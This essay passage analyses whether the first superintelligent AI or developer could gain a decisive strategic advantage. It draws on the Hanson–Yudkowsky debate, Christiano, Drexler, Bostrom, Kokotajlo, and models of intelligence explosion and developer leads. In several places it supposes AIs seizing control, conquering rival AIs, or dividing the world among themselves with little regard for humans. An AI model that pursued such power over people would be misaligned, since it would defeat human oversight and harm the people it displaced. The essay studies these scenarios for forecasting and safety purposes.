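One of the thirteen was Michael Nielsen, a physicist who worked on quantum computing. In *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, he defined a "dominant AI" as one that seizes control of every area in which humans think their own dominance is important. He doubted that one would arise, because very intelligent machines might lack the desire or the ability to run other people's lives. His example was Richard Feynman, who never ran for president. The machines might also want different resources from humans, just as humans and bacteria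 can both be considered dominant on Earth because they mostly live off different things.

Vinge liked the comparison, and suggested that superhuman minds might prefer to live on the surface of a neutron star, where they could exchange data faster. But he worried that less capable minds might stay on Earth. The comparison is also less reassuring than it sounds, because people kill bacteria when they need a clean operating theatre. Machines that needed land and electricity would compete with humans for both.

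Max More, a philosopher who helped to found the extropian movement, doubted that the change would be sudden and wrote that he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He pointed out that humans already have human-level intelligence, yet cognitive scientists have not used it to make themselves much smarter. Even a superintelligence would need money, experimental results and the cooperation of others, so it would mostly have to work at the pace of slower organizations. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity clearly improved.

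When the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford made a similar point, Vinge answered that superhuman minds would probably soon have their own infrastructure and not depend much on anyone else. Much of the later debate is about whether this is plausible. If one project can supply itself with everything it needs, the slowness of the outside world doesn't hold it back.

Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher, came closest to discussing the first-superintelligence claim directly. He asked whether any technology could give its first owner practically unlimited power over everyone else. Such a technology would have to be impossible to counter, even by simple means such as hiding. Its owner would have to be far enough ahead to stop others from developing anything similar, able to detect them if they tried, and willing to use the technology even if desperate opponents might strike back irrationally.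 Nuclear weapons failed this test because the United States could not stop other countries from building them. Sandberg thought superintelligence would probably fail it too, since competing groups would already have done much of the same research and built early prototypes.

He also argued that a small group would struggle to get far ahead in every field because it would lack the specialists, and if it hired them, it would no longer be small. He guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing technology indefinitely is somewhere between the population of a small nation and the entire world economy. This is a good argument about human groups, but an AI that could learn any trade and then make a million copies of itself might give one company the workforce of a small nation.

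Vinge argued for a fast transition by analogy. Animals adapt at the speed of natural selection, humans can try things out in their heads thousands of times faster, and computers would speed this up again. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, took him to mean that progress gets faster as processors do. He objected that progress had sped up greatly over the last hundred thousand years although brains ran no faster, and that computers had sped up greatly during the twentieth century without making the economy grow much faster. Hal Finney, a programmer, replied that computers might still be doing too little of the world's thinking to affect economic growth. Hanson answered that even if computers came to do most of it, output might double only every two years or so, perhaps too slowly for Vinge's scenario.

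Vinge admitted that a slow takeoff would be much safer and said he hoped for one. But when he ranked his scenarios that September, he ranked a very sudden takeoff in a network of many small systems as the most likely. Next was no singularity at all, because nobody would learn to manage such complex software. So although Vinge expected the change to be very fast, he did not think it had to start with a single machine.

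### Growth in modes

Hanson's main evidence comes from economic history. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) divides the last two million years into periods of hunting, farming and industry. World output doubled at a roughly steady rate within each of these "modes", and it grew more than a hundred times as fast in each mode as in the one before. For most of this history, output was roughly proportional to population, because nearly everyone lived close to subsistence.

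He fitted several curves to 54 estimates of world output. One adds together four exponential terms, including an extra one with a doubling time of 58 years between farming and industry. Another blends three terms, so that a new growth mode can replace the old one either abruptly or gradually. Both have an average error of less than 2 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single, constantly accelerating curve, which also reaches infinity in 2004.

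To predict the next mode, Hanson assumes that it will differ from the present one about as much as earlier modes differed from each other. In the blended curve, past transitions cut the doubling time by factors of roughly 150 to 240. (One of these is the transition from the growth of animal brains to the growth of the human population.) Dividing the curve's industrial doubling time of 6.3 years by those factors gives a week or two. He popularized the argument in 2008 in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. These are the doubling times in each version:

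| Version | Hunting | Farming | Industry | Next mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended curve (2000) | 224,000 years | 909 years | 6.3 years | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |
| Added terms (2000) | 230,000 years | 860 years | 15 years | 2.6 weeks to 4 years |
| Magazine article (2008) | 250,000 years | 900 years | 15 years | A week to a month |

The forecast in the magazine article does not follow from its other figures. Hanson wrote there that growth would speed up between 60-fold and 250-fold, which would cut the doubling time from 15 years to between about three weeks and three months. He had been more cautious in June 1998, when he gave a range of one month to four years for the next doubling time in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998).

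The blended curve, which Hanson preferred, has also fit later growth poorly. It implied that the industrial mode would become dominant in 2020 and that the economy was moving towards a doubling time of about six years. World output grows by about 3 percent a year, so it takes over 20 years to double. *Hyperbolic growth*, by Paul Christiano, lists past doublings. The one that ended in 1975 took 15 years, the next took 20, and the one after that was taking even longer.

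The ancient figures are also very uncertain. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, who had modelled long-run growth, thought the data were so bad that sophisticated mathematics might be no more informative than an ordinary argument. Three or four growth modes are a tiny sample. Hanson's history is a good reason not to assume that growth will stay at its present rate forever, but it doesn't support a forecast accurate to within a week.

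Yudkowsky pressed a different objection when he and Hanson debated the subject on their shared blog in 2008. He argued that everything in the economic record was the work of human brains with much the same design. People improved their tools, schools and institutions, but they could not use these improvements to rebuild the brain that made them. An AI that rewrites itself would do that, so Yudkowsky thought extrapolating from the economic record would be a mistake.

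He had illustrated this feedback in a 1996 essay, which Goertzel (2015) quotes in *Superintelligence*. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and then AIs running on them take over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The AIs now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three. The infinite series adds up to four years.

In 1998 Hanson replied that the human population had tripled since 1930 without a matching fall in the doubling time of computer hardware, and that no one would expect that time to halve if twice as many people worked on computers next year. Yudkowsky then said he had meant the series as an illustration, not as a plausible scenario. He still believed in the feedback, partly because he expected AIs to get smarter as well as faster.

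Yudkowsky is right that nobody has observed an economy in which the workers can redesign their own minds, but this lack of evidence makes both a sudden jump and a modest improvement hard to rule out. Hanson's growth modes also leave open who will own the growth. World output could double every two weeks with a million thriving companies or with one that had bought all the others. To argue for many powers, Hanson needs to explain why one project couldn't keep the gains to itself.

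### Small improvements that others can copy

Even a spectacular improvement in one of a tractor's thousands of parts usually makes the tractor only slightly better. In his IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson argues that most innovation consists of such small gains, and that most of them come from the people who build and use things rather than from research laboratories. No single laboratory can make them all, and each company's improvements become available to others as it sells its products and its employees change jobs.

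Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, explains why even a dramatic breakthrough may have little effect at first. If electricity cost nothing to produce, customers would still have to pay for delivery to their homes, which he says accounts for most of the price, so the grid would become the new bottleneck. He concludes that a single new technology is unlikely to produce explosive growth quickly, though the accumulation of all new technologies might in about a century and a half.

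The same paper argues that nobody owns the right to start a particular project in the distant future, whether it is a new kind of car or a colony on the Moon, so investors race to be first. If the winner will make a fortune, they will start as soon as they expect an ordinary profit, rather than wait until the project is easy, and will use up the extra value trying to beat one another. If this applies to AI, companies will start selling it when it is barely good enough to be worth buying. By the time anyone could build a superintelligence, the leader would have many competitors with nearly as much experience.

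Yudkowsky replied by comparing humans with chimpanzees. A human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts. The difference evolved in a few million years, which is a short time for evolution. Yet humans have been to the Moon, while chimpanzees use tools as simple as sticks for catching termites. An economist who had measured only the improvement in brains would have expected humans to have slightly better tools. Yudkowsky thought that AI might similarly go from unimpressive to overwhelming after a few changes to its design, even if each change looked small.

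In his comments at the symposium, Hanson offered a different explanation of what made humans special. He suggested that the most important recent step in evolution was general language, which let people spread their innovations widely. On this account, a human who grew up alone in a forest would not be much more impressive than a chimpanzee, and could not build a rocket or even make a decent axe. Humans pulled ahead of other animals because they could learn from millions of other people, which supports Hanson's view that progress depends on sharing.

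But this doesn't entirely answer Yudkowsky. Humans shared their innovations with one another and not with chimpanzees, so one species got nearly all the benefit. A million copies of the same AI could also share everything among themselves and nothing with outsiders. Hanson's argument is a reason to doubt that a lone genius would win, but a large and secretive team of machines would have the internal sharing that he thinks is powerful.

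### A company on its own

In 2008 Hanson imagined a company called UberTool asking investors for money. It has found a set of tools that are unusually good at improving one another. It plans to keep them secret, use them to make better tools, and stay out of the market until it is ready to take over one industry after another. Most investors would not take the pitch seriously. Hanson compared UberTool with Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who demonstrated the computer mouse and on-screen editing in 1968. Engelbart wanted his team to use computers to get better at improving computers. The tools were brilliant, but his team did not pull far ahead of the rest of the industry.

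Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's computers never improved his brain, which still had to do the difficult part of the work, and that a self-improving AI would not have this limit.

Suppose that building an AI requires ten equally expensive inputs, such as chips, electricity and programming tools. A hundred companies trade with one another, and each has 1,000 researchers, so that 10,000 people work on each input. They make every input 10 percent cheaper each year. For any company that buys from the others, the cost of building an AI halves in a little under seven years.

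Another company, Solo, makes everything itself. It also has 1,000 researchers, but it has to spread them over all ten inputs, so each input gets only 100. If progress is proportional to effort, each input gets 0.1 percent cheaper a year, and Solo needs nearly 700 years to halve its costs. This is why self-sufficient companies are rare.

If Solo replaced its researchers with AIs that were 100 times as productive, it would still only equal the companies that trade. To halve its costs in a month, it would need researchers about 8,000 times as productive as everyone else's. Hanson thinks that no project will get so far ahead before others have similar machines. Yudkowsky thinks that a machine able to think thousands of times faster than a human and improve its own design might easily get that far ahead.

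Solo could also buy the other companies' products while refusing to sell its own. It would then keep up with the market on every input and have its secret discoveries as well. If the secret were a way to make free electricity, Solo's costs would fall by only a tenth, but a secret way to replace human labour would be worth much more. Hanson says in the magazine article that about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly on wages, and that much of the rest is an indirect cost of labour. Intelligence is therefore one of the few inputs to which his argument about bottlenecks might not apply, at least once there has been time to build new factories.

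The other companies might refuse to trade with Solo on those terms, or their governments might tax it. Sandberg had also pointed out that even a very advanced group normally gains from trade, because it can specialize in what it does best and buy the rest. This would give Solo a reason to sell some of its services. But companies often sell a product while keeping secret how they make it, so trade might not reveal what made Solo's AI better.

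Yudkowsky thought that improvements to AIs might be hard to trade. If two AIs have very different designs, a better memory for one may be useless to the other, whereas two engineers can explain an idea to each other in English and two car makers can buy the same tyres. Hanson expected AI developers to standardize their parts, as other industries have, because anyone who could use parts from the whole world would do better than someone who made their own.

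Developers have since shared a great deal. Many of today's language models use the same basic architecture, the transformer, which Google's researchers published in 2017. Companies can also train one model on another's output, which transfers some skill without anyone having to look inside the original model. The evidence so far favours Hanson on this point, but that may change if companies stop publishing, or if AIs begin to redesign themselves in ways nobody else can follow.

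### Did being first matter less each time?

Hanson also argues that each great transition gave less of an advantage to those who started it. The ancestors of modern humans replaced nearly all their relatives. Neanderthals survive only as a percent or two of most living people's DNA. The first farming populations grew much faster than the hunting populations around them, but the two interbred, and some hunters took up farming. Britain started the Industrial Revolution, but by 1900 the United States and Germany were both making more steel. Britain now produces only about 3 percent of the world's output.

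Easier copying explains much of this pattern. Neanderthals could get genes for better brains from their neighbours only by having children with them. A hunter could learn to plant wheat, but the knowledge and the seeds might take generations to reach him. A German manufacturer could buy a British machine or hire the man who knew how to build it. If AI software is easier to copy than a steel mill, the leader's advantage should be smaller still.

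Three examples are weak evidence of a trend, and the speed of growth could easily reverse it. A people that took up farming 900 years late was only about one doubling behind. If the next economy doubles every two weeks, as Hanson has suggested, joining a year late would leave someone 26 doublings behind, a factor of more than 60 million. A latecomer would have to copy the leader within weeks to keep up. That might be possible by buying or stealing the software, but nobody can build a chip factory that fast with present methods. If Hanson's growth forecast is right, his argument about first movers requires ideas and machines to spread far faster than they do today.

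### What each side conceded

Hanson opened the 2008 debate by listing points on which he and Yudkowsky seemed to agree, including that machine intelligence would have an almost unprecedented impact and that some people should be thinking about how to make it friendly. He also accepted that historical trends are suggestive, but not strongly so. They disagreed mainly about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put this at less than 1 percent and thought Yudkowsky's estimate was over 10 percent.

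That difference is smaller than the tone of the debate suggests. Because the cosmic endowment is at stake, even half a percent would justify some research.

Yudkowsky conceded that AI might not advance in a sudden jump. Programmers who only partly understood what they were building might produce a mind that was useless at improving itself. Researchers could then improve it fairly smoothly, even to the ability of an average human. He thought this less likely than a sudden takeoff but knew of nothing that ruled it out.

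The language models of the 2020s have looked more like this smoother case. Each generation has done more than the last, through the work of thousands of people. But Yudkowsky conceded only a smooth path up to human ability, and he still expected a very fast takeoff once an AI understood enough to improve its own design.

### A slow takeoff, and AI as a set of services

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano predicted a slow takeoff, which he defined in testable terms as world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, more than six times the present rate, so even a "slow" takeoff would feel very fast to anyone who lived through it.

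His main reason is that people will probably build a slightly worse AI before they build a superintelligence. The worse AI would already be extremely useful, so companies would sell it and governments would buy it. The superintelligence would then arrive in a world already full of powerful AIs. It might have little chance of conquering that world, even if it could have conquered the world of 2018.

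Christiano also replied to the comparison with chimpanzees, arguing that evolution selected them for having surviving offspring and only incidentally for the ability to invent things. Once evolution began to favour whatever makes humans good at technology, there were many easy improvements left to make. AI developers are always trying to make their systems useful, so they should find the easy improvements as they go. This is a good reply if developers can tell which abilities will matter, but they might still leave an important one undeveloped for years, as evolution did.

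A slow takeoff weakens the case for a single winner but doesn't rule one out. A company that grew a little faster than everyone else for long enough would eventually own most of the economy. If Christiano is right, this is less likely to come as a surprise, so others would have more time to copy the company, regulate it or break it up.

Eric Drexler, the engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, questioned whether superintelligence would be a single agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he described a world of "comprehensive AI services", in which separate systems do separate jobs. One might design chips, another write software, and a third test the results. Together they could do anything a single superintelligent agent could, including developing new services, but none would need goals for the world as a whole.

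In this picture, AI still improves AI. A company could use one system to suggest a better way of training models and another to test it, then use the improved models to look for further improvements. This loop would involve many products and many people's decisions. No system in it would need the goal of preserving itself, just as a compiler has no goals for the programs it helps produce.

The main objection to Drexler's proposal is that customers want agents. Having a manager approve every step is slow, so a system that can pursue a goal for a week without supervision is worth more. Companies have worked hard to build such systems. Somebody could also connect Drexler's services and give the combination a goal. His proposal shows that superintelligent abilities don't require a superintelligent agent, but it doesn't show that people will refrain from making one.

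Drexler's argument also deals only with the possibility that a single powerful agent wins. It is weaker against a single powerful owner, because a company that owned all the best services could use them to dominate its rivals even if no machine acted to gain power.

### Are many powers any safer?

In chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom disputes the assumption that a world with many AIs would be better for humans because the AIs would keep one another in check. His first worry is that human wages might fall too low to pay for food. Something similar happened to horses in the United States, whose number fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 2 million by the early 1950s. Tractors and lorries did most of their work more cheaply, and a horse that couldn't earn its feed was worth more slaughtered than alive.

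Hanson largely agrees about wages. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, he explains that machines affect human pay in two opposite ways. They make the remaining human jobs more valuable, as mass-produced cars raised the pay of people who could design cars. They also replace workers, as cars replaced stable hands. The first effect dominates while machines can do only a few jobs, but the second can dominate once they can do most of them.

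Copying would make wages fall much more steeply. Suppose it costs a dollar a day to run a simulated accountant and almost nothing to copy one. As long as an accountant can earn more than a dollar a day, somebody will profit by making more copies, so wages will fall until they reach a dollar. That is just enough to keep a simulated accountant running, but a human accountant will be unable to live on it.

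Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a society of this kind. Its inhabitants, called ems, are simulations of particular human brains. Most are copies of a few hundred unusually productive people, and they typically think about a thousand times faster than humans. They live in crowded cities, work nearly all the time and earn little more than it costs to run them. The economy doubles every month or so. The era might last only a year or two before something else replaces it, but a typical em would experience that as a thousand years or more.

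He thinks humans could do well in such a world if they owned part of it. In the magazine article, he expects the wealth of land and business owners to grow about as fast as the economy. Even a small share of that wealth should let a person live comfortably. He also thinks robots that trade and work with humans would have little reason to exterminate them, just as tall people don't conspire to murder short ones.

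But many people own almost nothing except their ability to work, and they would need charity or a government that taxed the machines. Those with property would depend on the machines continuing to respect it. Trade would not guarantee that respect, since European settlers traded with Native Americans and still took most of their land. Tall people leave short people alone, but the two groups are similar in speed and usually need each other's work. Machines could be a thousand times faster than people and able to do without their work.

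The welfare of the ems might also be a concern. Bostrom asks whether lives of constant work for bare subsistence would be worth living, and whether the workers would even remain conscious, a question he also raised in the evolutionary scenarios of his 2004 paper. Hanson is more optimistic. He points out that most humans in history were poor, and thinks many of them still found their lives worth living.

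Bostrom also argues that a world of many powers might not last. A singleton could form years or centuries after the first superintelligence, in what he calls a second transition. One route is through "superorganisms", groups of copied minds that share the same goals. Human companies lose a lot of money when employees are lazy, dishonest or looking for a better job. A company staffed by loyal copies of the same mind could avoid most of these losses and grow much larger. The largest groups might then buy or conquer the rest.

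The other route is a binding treaty between machines that can inspect one another's code. With either route, Hanson could be right about the first superintelligence and Bostrom could still be right about the singleton hypothesis.

By 2026, people had nicknamed rule by a single AI "AI monotheism" and the alternative of many AIs "AI polytheism". One argument for many AIs of similar power is that a badly made one need not be fatal, and its makers can learn from it before they build the next. If a single AI is going to take over, its makers have to give it the right goals on the first attempt. However, competition among many AIs might slowly destroy this advantage through the kind of selection that Bostrom described in 2004.

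A leader might also fail to stay ahead for a political reason, which is that its rivals can unite against it. In strategy games where players build empires, a player with more land can support more cities and soldiers, and so can take even more land. This usually leads to an easy victory against computer opponents, but human players see what is happening and join forces against the leader. A group of AIs could do the same against a leading AI, which might be able to defeat any one of them but not all of them together.

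That works only if the others notice in time, trust one another enough to cooperate and are not already too far behind. The leader could try to divide them by offering some a share of its winnings. The AIs might also decide that fighting is wasteful and agree to split the universe in proportion to their power. Humans would get a share only if they still had something to bargain with, or if enough AIs cared what happened to them.

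## How large a lead the first developer could have

Rivals can unite effectively against the leading AI developer only if together they are still strong enough to challenge it. How much a lead matters depends on how fast AI is improving, so two people can agree that the first developer will be four months ahead and still disagree about whether it will have serious competition.

### Converting months into doublings

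Suppose the leader and the follower improve along the same exponential path, with the follower a time L behind. Capability doubles every d, so at time t the leader's capability is 2^(t/d) and the follower's is 2^((t − L)/d). Dividing one by the other gives

Leader's advantage = 2^(L/d)

With a four-month lead, the leader is twice as capable as the follower if d is four months, and 16 times as capable if d is one month. If d is one week, four months is about 17 doublings, and the leader is about 130,000 times as capable. The same formula gives these results for other leads:

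| Doubling time | 7-week lead | 4-month lead | 1-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2 |
| 4 months | 1.3 | 2 | 8 |
| 1 month | 3 | 16 | 4,100 |
| 1 week | 130 | 130,000 | 4.5 × 10^15 |

Capability here could mean how much research a developer's AIs can do in a day, which is different from power over other people.

As in the earlier example of falling recalcitrance, the leader's advantage can increase without limit if each doubling takes less time than the one before. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, give a simple example. One AI writes one research paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same computers can run two AIs. The next doubling is harder and takes three papers, but two AIs can write those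 in a month and a half. If this pattern continues, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last, and the total time for infinitely many doublings is

2 + 1.5 + 1.125 + … = 2 / (1 − 0.75) = 8 months

Now add a follower that does exactly the same thing one month later. If x is the time the leader has left before the end of its eight months, and the steps are smoothed into a curve, then

Leader's advantage = ((x + L) / x)^2.4

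The leader stays one month ahead of the follower, but its advantage in capability grows. With four months left, it is 1.7 times as capable as the follower. With one month left it is about 5 times as capable, with a week left 57 times, and with a day left 4,000 times.

No real AI would become infinitely capable. Growth would slow as the software approached physical limits, and the follower would reach the same limits a month later. If nobody interfered, the two would then be equally capable. The lead therefore also determines how long the leader has to use its advantage.

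### Kokotajlo's argument and its flaw

In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, argued that even a slow takeoff could leave one winner. He assumed, for the sake of argument, that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast. During the industrial era, a country 30 years ahead of the rest of the world could probably have conquered it. The battleship Dreadnought, which Britain launched in 1906, would have easily defeated any fleet from 1876. At 10 to 100 times that speed, a lead of four months to three years should be just as decisive, and technology projects quite often have leads that long.

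No country got 30 years ahead during the Industrial Revolution. Kokotajlo attributed this to foreigners having a whole economy to steal from and decades in which to do it, whereas an AI company might need to keep its secrets for only a few years. Britain tried to keep its secrets by banning skilled textile workers from emigrating. Samuel Slater left anyway in 1789, having memorized the design of the spinning machinery, and was soon running a mill in Rhode Island.

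A few months after publishing the argument, Kokotajlo noticed a serious mistake in it. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time, as he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* ("decisive strategic advantage"). If a company has 100 useful ideas that nobody else knows, and the rest of the world discovers 100 ideas a year, the company is a year ahead. If the world speeds up to 1,000 ideas a year, the same 100 ideas put the company only about five weeks ahead, and it would need 1,000 to stay a year ahead.

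Kokotajlo compares the developers to two identical cars that accelerate up a ramp onto a motorway, one three seconds after the other. If every developer keeps all its ideas secret, the distance between the cars grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Published research is like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. If the wind provides 90 percent of the first car's acceleration, the distance grows only slightly, and at motorway speed the second car covers it in much less than three seconds. Kokotajlo now thinks that if most progress is public, keeping a three-year lead throughout a slow takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century.

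The formula 2^(L/d) assumes that the lead, L, stays fixed when the doubling time, d, falls. That is right if each developer speeds up because of its own AI, since the follower has to wait until it has built an equally good one. But if the speed-up comes from discoveries that everyone can use, as Hanson expects, it reaches both developers at the same time. A follower that was one doubling behind then stays one doubling behind, so when d falls from four months to a week, L does too, and the leader remains only twice as capable.

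A developer can therefore get far ahead only if its private work causes most of its acceleration. Kokotajlo still thinks this could happen. He suggests that if one company did 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, it would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. He doesn't show how he arrived at 30 percent. His corrected model does give strong reason to expect a company with a much smaller share to see its lead shrink.

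### What would make progress accelerate

Eth and Davidson use a number, r, to compare the feedback from AI research with the growing difficulty of finding improvements. It is the number of times AI software doubles in capability when the total research ever done on it doubles. "Software" here means everything except the chips, including training methods and data.

Suppose that AIs do all the research and the number of chips is fixed. Doubling software capability then doubles the research they can do each month. The next doubling of capability requires 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last, so it takes 2^(1/r) / 2 times as long. Each doubling is therefore quicker than the one before if r is above 1, and slower if r is below 1. The table shows the time needed for ten doublings, or a thousandfold improvement, if the first takes a month.

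| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 85 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 4.5 years |
| 1 | 1 | 10 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 months |
| 3 | 0.63 | 2.7 months |

The effect of automating research four months before anyone else depends heavily on r. If r is 2, the first developer would approach the physical limits in about three and a half months, before its rival had started. If r is 0.5, the first developer would be 1.4 times as capable as its rival a year after starting, and only 7 percent more capable after five years.

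KatjaGrace asked readers of *Superintelligence* why people expect invested money to grow at a steady exponential rate but think that intelligence might explode. Bank savings correspond to r = 1, because the interest rate doesn't depend on the balance. An intelligence explosion would be like a bank that paid higher rates on larger balances.

To estimate r, researchers compare how fast software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown. If efficiency doubles twice while effort doubles once, r is about 2. Eth and Davidson report estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI for several kinds of software. The central estimate for image recognition is 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. For computer chess it is 0.8, for linear programming 1.1, and for programs that solve a standard type of logic puzzle 3.5.

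These figures mostly measure efficiency, such as how much computing a program needs to reach a given score. Eth and Davidson think new abilities and better ways of using a finished model could each raise r by up to a factor of two, so they guess that r is currently between 1 and 4. They then lower the estimate to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more chips every year and the AIs in their scenario would not. By the table above, a thousandfold improvement would take a little over three months if r is 2 and 85 years if r is 0.5.

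The range is so wide partly because the data are poor. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives estimates for three areas of AI that also fall on both sides of 1, and warns that the measures of research effort and progress are both very imperfect. A reader of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a related Forethought paper, complained that half the inputs to one important estimate were guesses by five laboratory employees. He worried that the formal presentation would make these guesses look like evidence. This is a fair criticism of any precise forecast, but it does less to weaken the claim that r could be above 1, since ignorance doesn't make a high value less likely than a low one.

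### Chips, training runs and harder ideas

The most direct objection to a software explosion is that AI research requires experiments, which require chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10 percent of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of its models. The rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a finished model. A million automated researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.

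Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the computing power experiments need. If an improved method lets someone train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, everyone with a laptop can run experiments on that scale. The AIs could also design experiments more carefully, stop them as soon as the answer was clear, and learn from small ones, as OpenAI did when it predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power.

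Some discoveries may work only on a large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite one study in which the methods for the main phase of training became 2.5 times as efficient each year for the largest models, but only 1.5 times for small ones. If so, researchers with a fixed number of chips would lose a source of progress that their predecessors had. Nobody has measured how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. One attempt, which used changes in the relative prices of researchers and chips, was inconclusive.

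Training a large model may also take months, which would be a severe limit if every generation had to train the next from scratch. Eth and Davidson suggest that developers could use some of each gain in efficiency to shorten the training. If training became 30 times as efficient, a developer could finish in a third of the time and still train the new model with ten times as much effective computing power. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

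Progress might also speed up for a while and then stall. Suppose that building a model involves two steps, each of which uses half the computing, and AI makes one of them a thousand times as efficient. The total computing needed falls only by about half, because the other step uses as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts". The first developer to have one might pull ahead quickly, but in this example the gain could never exceed a factor of two. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that AI may improve mainly at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as making code run faster. A developer could then have a huge lead in writing efficient code and hardly any in diplomacy or biology.

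Thorstad argues more broadly in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* that a claim as extraordinary as an intelligence explosion needs very strong evidence, and that its defenders have not provided it. He argues that good ideas usually become harder to find, that growth tends to run into bottlenecks, and that physical limits eventually stop it. He adds that many measures of intelligent performance improve only steadily while the resources behind them grow exponentially.

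Ideas can get much harder to find without stopping an intelligence explosion. The best-known example of ideas getting harder to find is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that keeping this up in 2014 took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But an 18-fold increase is only about four doublings of research effort, and transistor counts doubled about 21 times over the same period. That is about five doublings of transistor counts for each doubling of research effort, which makes r about 5, far above the threshold for an explosion.

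Thorstad's point about performance is a better objection. Doubling the transistors on a chip doesn't double the research done with it, and the calculation of r matters only if gains in software lead to gains in research. If an AI has to become ten times as efficient before it gets noticeably better at choosing experiments, most of the feedback disappears. Greater efficiency does let a developer run more copies, but extra copies add less if they all have the same idea or need the same chips.

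How much evidence is needed also depends on the decision it informs. Thorstad is right that estimates of r ranging from 0.5 to 2 don't justify confidence in an explosion. But a developer doesn't need that confidence to have good reason to measure r before automating its research. It is enough if half the plausible range would put one company far beyond its rivals within months.

### How close the developers are now

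The leading developers have been close to one another so far. Epoch AI counts 17 changes of leader from February 2024 through June 2026, and the median leader stayed in front for about seven weeks. Edwards and Emberson estimated in May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the frontier.

A company can hold first place for a year with its rivals only a month behind, so time in first place doesn't measure the size of a lead. But when the leader changes this often, several developers must be within a few months of one another. Eth and Davidson estimate that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months. At that rate, a four-month lead gives an advantage of about 60 percent. If the leader's own AI shortened the doubling time to a week, the same four months would give the 130,000-fold advantage in the first table. The present gap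 is therefore reassuring only while progress continues at roughly its present speed.

A company could also pull ahead through money. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which produce better AI. Kokotajlo points out that a leading company may also find it easier to attract talented employees and investors. But the leader changed seventeen times in under two and a half years, which suggests that these advantages have not yet been strong enough to keep anyone in front. Each of the main competitors has also been able to raise money.

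There are signs that AI is already speeding up AI research, but the size of the effect is unclear. Cunningham and colleagues collect several measures. In a survey by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. A document that Anthropic published with its model Claude Mythos Preview gives a figure of about 4, also based on self-reports. The amount of code that each engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but more code does not necessarily bring a proportional increase in discoveries. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its research had become more automated, but that it had not seen a sustained doubling of its pace.

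Cunningham and colleagues also calculate whether the feedback is strong enough to keep progress accelerating without more people or chips. They measure capability in points on an index made by Epoch AI, and estimate that each doubling in the efficiency of AI algorithms adds about 4.5 points. They assume that research effort and efficiency have both been tripling every year, which implies that effort must double each time efficiency does to keep the pace steady. For AI to provide that increase alone, each extra point would have to make research about 15 percent more productive. Based on engineers' reports, they estimate that the gain since the launch of coding agents has been about 9 percent per point. At that rate, a doubling in efficiency raises research productivity by only about 50 percent, so progress would slow down if nothing else grew.

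The authors call this a rough, back-of-the-envelope calculation, and different inputs easily change the result. The highest estimate they list has efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. Putting that figure into their formula lowers the threshold from 15 percent to about 7, which is below the estimated gain of 9. Other evidence would raise the threshold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing that AI used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If this means total research effort has been growing ninefold a year rather than threefold, without speeding up progress, the threshold is about 31 percent.

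Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per point has been increasing, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They estimate how much today's AIs help human researchers, whereas Eth and Davidson ask what would happen once AIs did all the research, when every gain in efficiency would add AI researchers. The feedback could therefore be too weak to sustain itself today but strong enough later.

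### Hidden leads and stolen ones

Comparisons of released models can miss a lead inside a company. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 but did not release it until March 2023. During those seven months, anyone who ranked OpenAI by its public models would have underestimated it. If a leader waits seven months to release a model and its rival waits one, the leader's true lead is six months longer than it appears. Such comparisons can also overstate the lead, since the rival may be the one delaying a release.

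Secrecy would probably matter most during an intelligence explosion. A company whose AI was improving every week would have little reason to prepare each version for customers. It might also prefer to use its chips for research rather than rent them out. The company would then drop in public rankings while its actual lead grew. Eth and Davidson recommend that developers measure their software progress and disclose it to trusted third parties, which would make such a lead easier to notice.

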